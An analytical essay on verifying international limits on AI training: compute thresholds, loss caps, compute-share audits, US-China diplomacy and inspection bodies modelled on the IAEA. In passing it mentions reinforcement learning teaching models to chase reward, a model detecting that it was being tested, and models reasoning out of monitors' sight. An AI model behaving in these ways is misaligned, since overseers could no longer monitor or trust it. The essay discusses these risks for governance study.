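Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If C₀ is the compute that a capability needs now and g is the yearly gain, the compute it needs after t years is:

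C(t) = C₀ / g^t

A 10^26 FLOP run needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days. With g = 6, the same capability takes 2.8×10^24 FLOP two years later, or about 900 H100s for 90 days. Those chips would draw less than a megawatt. With Nvidia's newer B200s, the run would need only about 400 chips.

Hidden data centres become harder to find much sooner. Satellites can reliably detect clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and at the sixfold rate the required cluster would fall below that size after eight months.

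However, the rate is very uncertain. MIRI's draft treaty uses an estimate of threefold a year. An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) implies a much lower rate. Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

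| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 32,000 | 17,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| 3-fold (MIRI's draft) | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 32,000 | 5,300 | 900 | 150 |

Nobody has shown that any of these rates holds at the frontier. Patel and Han studied only published pretraining methods, using up to 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of a 10^26 run. The leading companies also have unpublished methods, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests these make a large difference, though it gives no yearly rate.

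Figures from OpenAI suggest that progress in pretraining sped up in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since February than from 2022 to early 2026. Part of that may come from larger training runs rather than greater efficiency. According to 机器之心, METR also noted that scores on a broad capability index had not accelerated as much.

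Also, only developers who know the new methods can reach a given capability with less compute. If Anthropic really is more efficient than its competitors, a secret project in another country would have to rediscover its methods, steal them or read about them to match that efficiency. This is a problem for Plan A, which would publish AI research on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to exploit it. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may already be big enough, and a commenter on the same post concluded that Plan A's pause could not last as long as hoped.

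An organisation that can train a model can't necessarily use it widely. With only 900 chips, it could run far fewer copies than a company with 320,000, so it would struggle to automate research at the same pace or serve a whole country. This limit is less reassuring if a few copies are enough to do serious harm, for example by helping to design a weapon.

Legislators could keep lowering the threshold. Moving from 10^26 to 10^25 buys about 15 months at the sixfold rate and 25 months at the threefold rate. After that they would need to lower it again, and each reduction brings in smaller clusters that are harder to find. (How much this matters depends on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive.)

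### A limit on pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring a property of the model instead of the effort that went into it. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. For each token, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average, over all n tokens, of minus the logarithm of that probability:

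L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss (L) of 0.69, and raising that probability to 0.6 would lower the loss to 0.51. Perplexity expresses the same information as e^L, which is 2 in the first case and 1.67 in the second. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, and Pachocki regards this ability as the source of most of the intelligence that later training stages draw out.

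OpenAI published its models' losses on text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If loss keeps falling at the 0.156 a year that Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, OpenAI will enter that range in two or three months.

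Pachocki suggests that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each company would promise not to cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't name anyone to judge whether a company has met the milestone.

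Loss has advantages over an operation count. It automatically reflects better algorithms and data, so a limit on loss doesn't erode as a limit on compute does. It doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when there is still time to stop. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) was unsure that perplexity was the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

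Kaplan likes loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's own curve in response, but has three objections to using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table uses OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
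| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum.

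Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some idea of how much a cap would slow progress. Ivanov fitted a linear model to 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each one's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% interval from about a third to three quarters of the current speed. The slowdown may be smaller still, because companies would put more effort into the stages the cap doesn't cover. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

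Kaplan also objects that developers could easily raise their measured loss without harming the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Developers might change how training winds down at the end, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift away from the format the model was trained on. By contrast, a company that wanted a lower capability score would have to make its product worse or lie about it. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every word containing one, so its loss is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. In some cases, such as a switch to a new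 training objective, it may be unclear whether the company is cheating.

The remaining objection is that a cap could make models less safe. Companies would build smaller pretrained models and apply much heavier reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers wanted. Anthropic scored four of its recent models for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The evidence is thin because it covers only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan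 accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

Larsen and colleagues raise a problem that Kaplan's objections don't cover, which is that researchers under a loss cap could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large model. Progress would then jump if the cap were lifted or someone broke it, and anyone who stole the methods could use them at any time. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. Even without that restriction, they think a loss cap would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

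Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements:

- a capability score taken after all training has finished;
- tests of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans are still involved.

Embedded evaluators would check these figures on unreleased models. This matters because the most capable models are no longer public. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

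### A limit on the share of compute spent on research

Another proposal co-written by Thomas Larsen, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), returns to counting compute but would limit how much of it a company uses to make AI more capable. In its example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Companies could sell some of the capacity freed from research, so the limit would hurt them less than switching chips off.

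The procedure has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records the chip-hours of every job, who ran it, when, and on which type of chip. Research jobs also need a record of their code and data, and of any other jobs or AI agents they started. For inference, the log names the model, counts the tokens and keeps the conversation, unless the customer has a contract that forbids storing it.
2. **Classification.** The company converts all chip-hours into a common unit and estimates how much capacity stood idle. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.
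3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and an estimate of its errors. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, so that readers can judge the classification.
4. **Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even then, but nobody has tested this design. If they mean 6% of all the company's compute, a company with 320,000 H100s could misreport about 2.4×10^26 FLOP a year, more than twice California's threshold. An audit with that much error would be useless for enforcing a ban on individual runs, but the error matters less here because the aim is to slow research as a whole. A company that reported 20% and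 used 26% would still be far below 66%.

Classifying the work is harder than adding it up. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts would apply in much the same way and that companies couldn't escape by relabelling their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but safety research would then use up the allowance too. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and prefer to err by counting harmless work as capabilities work.

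Limiting the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research also doesn't limit the total amount. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be doing as much capabilities research as before within about 16 months. A lasting slowdown would need a limit on total research compute, or a share that kept shrinking. The company could also move its chips back to research at any time, so breaking the agreement would produce a sudden jump, just as it would under a loss cap.

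Anthropic published a breakdown of its compute use in September 2026, two months before Dean and Larsen set out their rules for logging and auditing. It was a first disclosure of this kind. The other leading companies would need to use the same categories before anyone could compare their figures. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies include such figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports, where a false statement carries real penalties.

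### What a rival could check

The proposals so far are mostly designed for companies that outsiders can inspect and courts can punish. A rival government would also care about the link between compute and danger, but it would have much less access.

| Measure | Link to danger | Ease of checking by a rival | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one run | Weak, and falling as algorithms improve | Best, because chips and power leave physical traces | Fair, though better algorithms defeat it without any cheating |
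| Pretraining loss | Moderate, because it leaves out reinforcement learning | Hard without access to the model's weights | Poor unless auditors can read the code and data |
| Capability tests after training | Strongest, for abilities that the tests cover | Hard, and the tests may need many long runs | Fair, since a model that looks weak is harder to sell |
| Share spent on capabilities research | Indirect, since it governs speed and not the level reached | Hardest, because it requires job logs and judgements of purpose | Depends on the definition and on the auditors |

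If the two sides had a trusted cluster like the one Shavit proposed for re-running training, they could measure loss with little compute. Processing a million tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2×10^18 operations, at two per parameter per token, which one H100 could do in less than an hour and a half. The verifier could choose fresh text after the developer had committed to the weights, so the developer couldn't prepare for it. The verifier would still have to establish that the developer had handed over its best model. The two governments would also need to use the same text and units, since OpenAI's 0.76 and Anthropic's 0.237 come from different tests and can't be compared.

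Capability tests have the same access problem, and governments could also game them. Kaplan trusts these scores more than loss because a commercial developer gains nothing by making its product look weak. That argument is much weaker for a government project, which has no customers and would lose very little by training a model to fail the inspectors' tests.

Compute shares seem the least suitable for a treaty, at least at first. A Chinese inspector would have to read descriptions of an American company's research projects and decide what each was for. The company would consider those descriptions some of its most valuable secrets, and the two governments could disagree in good faith about how to classify a project.

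An operation count could still be useful as a trigger. For example, a developer whose run exceeded 10^25 FLOP could have to bring the finished model to the trusted cluster, where both sides would measure its loss and capabilities before it went into use. The threshold would determine only which models to examine, so a rough link between compute and danger might be good enough. The threshold would still have to fall as algorithms improved. At the sixfold rate, it would reach 10^24 FLOP after another 15 months, and a 90-day run of that size would take only about 320 chips.

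## Would the United States and China agree?

If the threshold has to fall every year or two, the United States and China would have to agree repeatedly, and they haven't yet agreed on a first threshold. Whether they could depends on whether inspections would make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, and whether each government would prefer a well-policed deal to no deal.

### When keeping the deal pays

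Suppose a government scores the possible outcomes of an agreement to limit training. Mutual restraint is worth 3. Undetected cheating is worth 5, because the cheat pulls ahead while its rival holds back. Detected cheating is worth 1, since the rival resumes its own training and may impose penalties. If inspectors detect a violation with probability p, cheating is worth on average:

5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p

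Complying is worth 3, so it pays once detection passes one half. More generally, if R is the value of restraint, U of undetected cheating and D of detected cheating, complying pays when:

p > (U − R) / (U − D)

Inspectors therefore don't have to catch everything. Four independent methods that each had a 20% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 59% of the time.

A government that also fears a secretly trained model might escape its control would find winning the race less attractive. If undetected cheating is worth only 3.5, the required detection rate drops to one fifth, which one of those four weak methods could achieve alone. Convincing leaders that the danger is real could therefore help a treaty as much as better measuring devices. The numbers are invented to illustrate how much the answer depends on what leaders believe about AI and about the deal.

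| Situation | Restraint | Undetected cheating | Detected cheating | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Leaders fear the technology | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 20% |
| Harsher penalties | 3 | 5 | −1 | 33% |
| The deal keeps this country in second place | 2 | 5 | 1 | 75% |

The model covers whether a government would keep a deal it has already signed, but not whether it would sign one. An American president who expects to win the race might value having no deal at 4, and would then not sign even if detection were perfect. The model also assumes that the rival complies. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for a government only if it is confident that its rival is constrained too. Each side therefore needs good information about the other, and a treaty that made only one country transparent would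 fail.

Detection also has to lead to consequences. If inspectors catch 70% of violations but governments act on only 60% of the findings, a cheat faces consequences 42% of the time, which is too low in the basic example. A finding that arrives after the secret model is finished may be of little use. False alarms also do damage because they punish honest states. If a complying country had a 10% chance of a false accusation that harmed it as much as a true one, the required detection rate would rise from 50% to 55%.

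Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests a deal that would be easier to sign. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sudden jump in chip use or AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and would slow or pause certain kinds of development when those signs appeared. Neither side would give up anything until then, so a leader who doubts the danger would lose little by signing. But most of the warning signs are visible only from inside a company. Chip use is the main exception, and it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

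### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China began 2025 with one notable commitment on AI: President Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, proposed building on that agreement with an official dialogue about military AI.

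Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed guardrails but signed nothing.

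In September, officials held the first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. In separate statements, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

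These were modest steps. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two countries had only "agreed to sign" a related memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Both leaders had also rebuffed calls from the American tech industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

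The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods of testing models and to alert each other to serious incidents. He didn't commit either country to slowing AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting.

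Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is weak evidence, because BigGo is a news aggregator and neither government is known to have published a list of guardrails. The leaders sounded far apart in public. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes Xi calling for AI to stay under human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

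The day after the meeting, Bessent said one thing the two sides had agreed on was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The commitment would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would need to see inside a command system, and an officer who approves every AI recommendation within a second is still technically involved.

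| Date in 2026 | What the leaders or officials announced | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| May | An AI dialogue | Beijing announced it, with no parallel American statement |
| September | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments published matching statements |
| 10 November | Sharing of methods for testing models | Bessent said he expected it |
| 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" | A news aggregator reported it |
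| 20 November | Human involvement in major military action | Bessent described it in an interview |

The September announcements are the firmest of these, but even they are public statements with no known treaty text. None of the items is known to include verification of training. The incident channel relies on each country to report its own accidents, and the other country has no agreed way to check those reports or detect accidents its rival conceals.

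A channel for discussing AI incidents could eventually make inspections easier to negotiate. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity experts, introduced in phases. The two governments would consult after an incident and review it, so one could at least ask the other to explain what the other's model had done. The structure borrows from an existing forum in which the two militaries discuss incidents at sea. Engineers who had worked together on a few such reviews would be better prepared to negotiate inspections than trade officials who had exchanged statements.

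The leaders' next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. On 5 December, RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported Trump's announcement that Xi would attend. Trade may take up much of their time, because AsiaOne expects the meeting to settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. The summit also looks unpromising for a wider AI agreement, since Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda.

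### What China wants

Chinese officials talk about global rules much more warmly than American ones do. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to govern AI well together. He wanted them to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and to keep AI development under human control. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in September that China wanted a fair system of global governance centred on the United Nations and was ready to keep talking to the United States.

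Neither man mentioned inspections or a limit on training. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that when Amodei asked for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". So China supports AI governance in general but rejects this form of it, at least when an American company proposes it.

Singer attributes the ministry's reaction partly to fierce opposition to American attempts to contain China's economy. He thinks the position may change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the payoff example, such evidence would lower the value of undetected cheating from 5 towards 3.5. Such a change seems plausible, but relying on it would mean waiting for Chinese models to become more dangerous.

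Some Chinese scholars are more optimistic. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says the two countries are beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety and urges both governments to move quickly. It describes growing concern among the heads of leading labs, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, as a good sign. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) published an analysis that called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make stability between the countries more durable.

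These views show that experts in China can openly discuss AI safety with Americans. They are weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would sign, because scholars at Chinese institutions have good reasons not to stray far from official policy in public.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi describing a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", a phrase that the official accounts repeat and that matters for any treaty. A speed limit that kept American companies permanently six months ahead would be hard to present in those terms. A fixed cap would suit China better, but the United States would lose its lead.

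### A joint paper on verification

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the non-profit Safe AI Forum on 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draw on past cooperation between the two countries to explore what joint verification could achieve and where its limits lie. Their premise is that each country can commit to more if it can confirm that the other is keeping its word.

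They start from the idea that a governance goal has to become a concrete claim before anyone can check it. Wang and Xi have both endorsed the goal "Keep AI under human control", but an inspector would need a claim that could be found true or false, such as "No developer used a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP before it passed these tests". So far, almost everything American and Chinese officials have agreed on has been a goal rather than a claim of this kind.

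Shih and colleagues then discuss three approaches that they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, oversight relies on people with access, such as inspectors and embedded evaluators; proof on evidence about a particular computation, such as repeated training segments or cryptographic proofs; and infrastructure on the chips, network taps and meters. Combining them makes sense because they fail in different ways.

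Shih and colleagues make cautious recommendations for the near term. They want more research and testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry, to find practical arrangements that both countries could accept. They also look at how the two countries could do this research in a way that both trust. This may be the most valuable part, because neither government would have much trust in equipment that the other had designed. Joint development would let each side watch for sabotage from the start, though each would also learn how the other might try to cheat.

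The paper doesn't bind anyone, and neither government is known to have endorsed it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a more limited form of cooperation, "AI safety in parallel", that could start sooner. The two countries would share selected information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. They would discuss sensitive subjects in the official dialogue and the rest in unofficial meetings of experts. This requires no inspections, because a country that receives a useful test can try it on its own models. It would help both sides build safer models, but it wouldn't give either any assurance about the other.

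### Using chips as leverage

Americans who do want a deal disagree on how to get one. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in *Lawfare*, that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to win an agreement that constrains both countries. The most obvious target is China's access to advanced computing.

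Amodei has publicly supported strict controls on chip sales to China since at least January 2025. In practice, the global step of his plan would therefore mean keeping those controls and negotiating from a position of strength. The lead that the controls protect would also give American companies time to slow down without falling behind.

The two approaches differ on chips. Goldstein and Salib see the threat as a way to get a deal, so it works only if the United States would hold back once China agreed. Amodei values the controls in themselves, but controls that stay whatever China does give it no reason to sign. A deal under permanent controls would also resemble the last case in the table, where restraint is worth only 2 and inspectors need to catch 75% of violations.

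Threats could make a signed agreement easier to police. If a cut-off lowered the payoff from detected cheating from 1 to −1, the required detection rate would fall from 50% to 33%. But this would deter only Chinese cheating, and China would want an equally strong penalty for American violations. It has one available. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, and ABC News reports that in September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments. Threatening China with a cut-off could therefore cause a shortage in the United States and put the trade truce at risk.

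It is also uncertain how much force the threat has now. Bessent said in November that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. Threatening to withhold chips has little force if Chinese companies are ordering so few. But Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, so better chips should be worth a great deal to Chinese developers. The leverage will shrink as Chinese production grows, which is an argument for using it soon.

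Washington had just tightened its export controls again, and Bessent defended them by saying that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He did not offer to relax the controls in return for limits on training. On chips, the administration therefore seems closer to Amodei than to Goldstein and Salib, though without Amodei's aim of negotiating a slowdown.

A trade in stages might suit both countries better than a standing ban or a sudden cut-off. The United States could license a batch of chips for a site that inspectors monitor, and license the next batch only if the first site passed inspection. China would gain computing power from the first day, the United States would learn where the chips were, and each side would risk one batch at a time. However, the arrangement wouldn't cover smuggled or Chinese-made chips, and American officials would have to accept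 faster AI development in China in exchange for being able to see more of it.

### Chipmaking states and the United Nations

The United States and China can't verify an agreement entirely by themselves. Most key suppliers of AI chips are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments could give both sides access to factory records. Those governments could also refuse to supply a country that broke the agreement, and that penalty might look more legitimate than one Washington imposed alone.

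Beijing would have reason to doubt them, because all three depend on the United States for their security. Taiwan is the hardest case. China claims the island and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state, yet a chip count that left out TSMC would be close to useless. The IAEA already inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan, even though Taiwan isn't a member. A similar technical arrangement could cover TSMC's factories, with inspectors reporting figures to Washington and Beijing.

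Other countries that host data centres would also have to take part. If Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, a secret project can too, and inspections limited to the United States and China would miss it. Hosts such as Malaysia would have to declare their large clusters and admit inspectors. They would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or to the best models.

The draft treaty from MIRI, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join. That is hard to reconcile with China's stated wish for a central UN role and with Trump's dislike of anything "globalist". The UN could still do useful work that neither power would find threatening, such as publishing scientific assessments of the risks and giving other countries a say in standards. American and Chinese inspectors could check each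 other's sites directly and send only a summary to the UN, which would keep secrets out of a body with 193 members.

The UN would be much less useful for punishing a violation by the United States or China. Both are permanent members of the Security Council, so each could veto any binding measure against itself. The Council could act against a smaller country that hosted a forbidden training run, as long as no permanent member vetoed the measure.

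## What an inspection body needs and why it takes years

Governments can't respond to a violation until someone has established that it happened. An inspection body for AI would have five jobs:

1. Receive each state's declarations of its chips, data centres and large training runs, and keep them up to date.
2. Inspect the sites and look after the measuring devices there.
3. Analyse secret evidence, such as model weights and training data, without leaking it.
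4. Decide what to do about findings that neither clear a state nor convict it.
5. Report breaches to the governments that can respond.

Declarations of large training runs could start soonest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before such a run, and the company renting out the chips checks for that notice before granting access. The Board would begin with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify, because sophisticated checks built into the chips would take a few years to develop and spread.

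Confidential analysis is further off because it needs a kind of data centre that doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral site, preferably in a third country, that both sides would build, guard and monitor together. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device inside if it feared an attack on the site. Construction could plausibly start now, but no publicly known method would secure the site against the most capable governments. Several of the schemes Harack and colleagues propose rely on this data centre, so the prospects for verifying AI agreements would be much worse if it turned out that nobody could build one.

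### Tools to borrow from nuclear inspectors

The IAEA already does versions of all five jobs. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools the agency uses to assess national nuclear programmes and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec rated the tools, taking into account how technically difficult an AI version would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it, and whether it could be ready within a year. The paper discusses three of the tools in detail.

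| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High | Incomplete coverage |
| Voluntary reporting | Companies disclose incidents, outside audits and red-team results beyond what the law requires | Medium | Companies can stop whenever they like |
| Physical inventory listing | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | No international body can demand it |

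The IAEA's database takes little work to run. Its software collects new articles twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without government permission, but it would mostly contain information that nobody was trying to hide.

Listing the hardware in a building is technically simple, but Krawec gives inventories a low rating because no central authority exists to require them. Governments could require them under national law without waiting for a treaty, and would then have inventories to exchange when negotiations began.

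An AI inspection body could also combine evidence the way the IAEA does. The IAEA compares a state's reports with evidence from IAEA inspectors and with outside information, such as news and tips from other governments. To escape detection, a false declaration therefore has to match evidence that the state doesn't control.

Many of the agency's other tools measure nuclear material and are much harder to copy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Any trained expert could check that reading against an objective standard. No test shows as conclusively whether an AI model will cause harm.

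Nuclear work also leaves traces. Inspectors can wipe a wall with a cloth and find microscopic particles of enriched uranium long after the work stopped. A chip keeps no such trace of a training run once its owner has erased the memory. Someone has to record the evidence during the run, so the measuring devices have to be in place before it starts, and an inspectorate that arrives late may never reconstruct what it missed.

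### When the evidence is unclear

Much of the evidence will be ambiguous. A power reading may look odd because a cooling pump failed, or a whistleblower may know only part of a story. Baker and colleagues list responses that a verifier could try in turn:

1. Ask for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides.
2. Investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by sampling more chips and interviewing more staff.
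3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. Tests could reveal more than a yes or no, and in the extreme case foreign inspectors could read the code.
4. Demand that some or all of the state's declared clusters stay off during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability.

The second step also gives operators a reason to keep good records. When the IAEA can't resolve a discrepancy, it may have a nuclear plant recount its entire inventory, which is slow and expensive. The last step is meant to stop a state from building one large violation out of many small, deniable ones. A precautionary shutdown would give the fastest reassurance about known sites, but it could cost an innocent company a great deal and would do nothing about a hidden cluster.

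Harack and colleagues suggest calling in human assessors when automated tests can't settle a case. The assessors would work inside the neutral data centre, examine whatever evidence the accused state had agreed to show, and send out a single bit per judgement, compliant or not. The idea has some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

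Nobody can make assessors forget what they learn during an inspection. A moderate safeguard would ban them from working for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards. An extreme one might require them to live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

The body also has to decide quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. A follower that broke the deal at the start would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, but one that broke it two years later would need only 5.7 months. In the model, a voluntary agreement needs this response window to be at least 6.9 months. With less time, no amount of monitoring would both deter cheating and keep the countries willing to take part. The window becomes too short after about 19 months.

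If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the outset. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, including that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from elsewhere. But they suggest that drawing conclusions about each country roughly once a year, as the IAEA does, would be too slow. If it took two months to notice a violation, a 6.9-month window would leave less than five months to investigate it, argue about it and respond.

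### An agency, a commission or a network

A new international agency would have its own inspectors and could cover every country that makes or hosts chips. It would also take the most work to set up, because it would need a treaty, a budget and staff whom all its members accept. Harack and colleagues think institutions are most valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together, but they take no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

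A commission of only the United States and China could start sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. The United States created an inspection agency the next month, and its inspectors were visiting Soviet missile sites by July. But they were counting missiles, which is much easier than establishing what a computer calculated.

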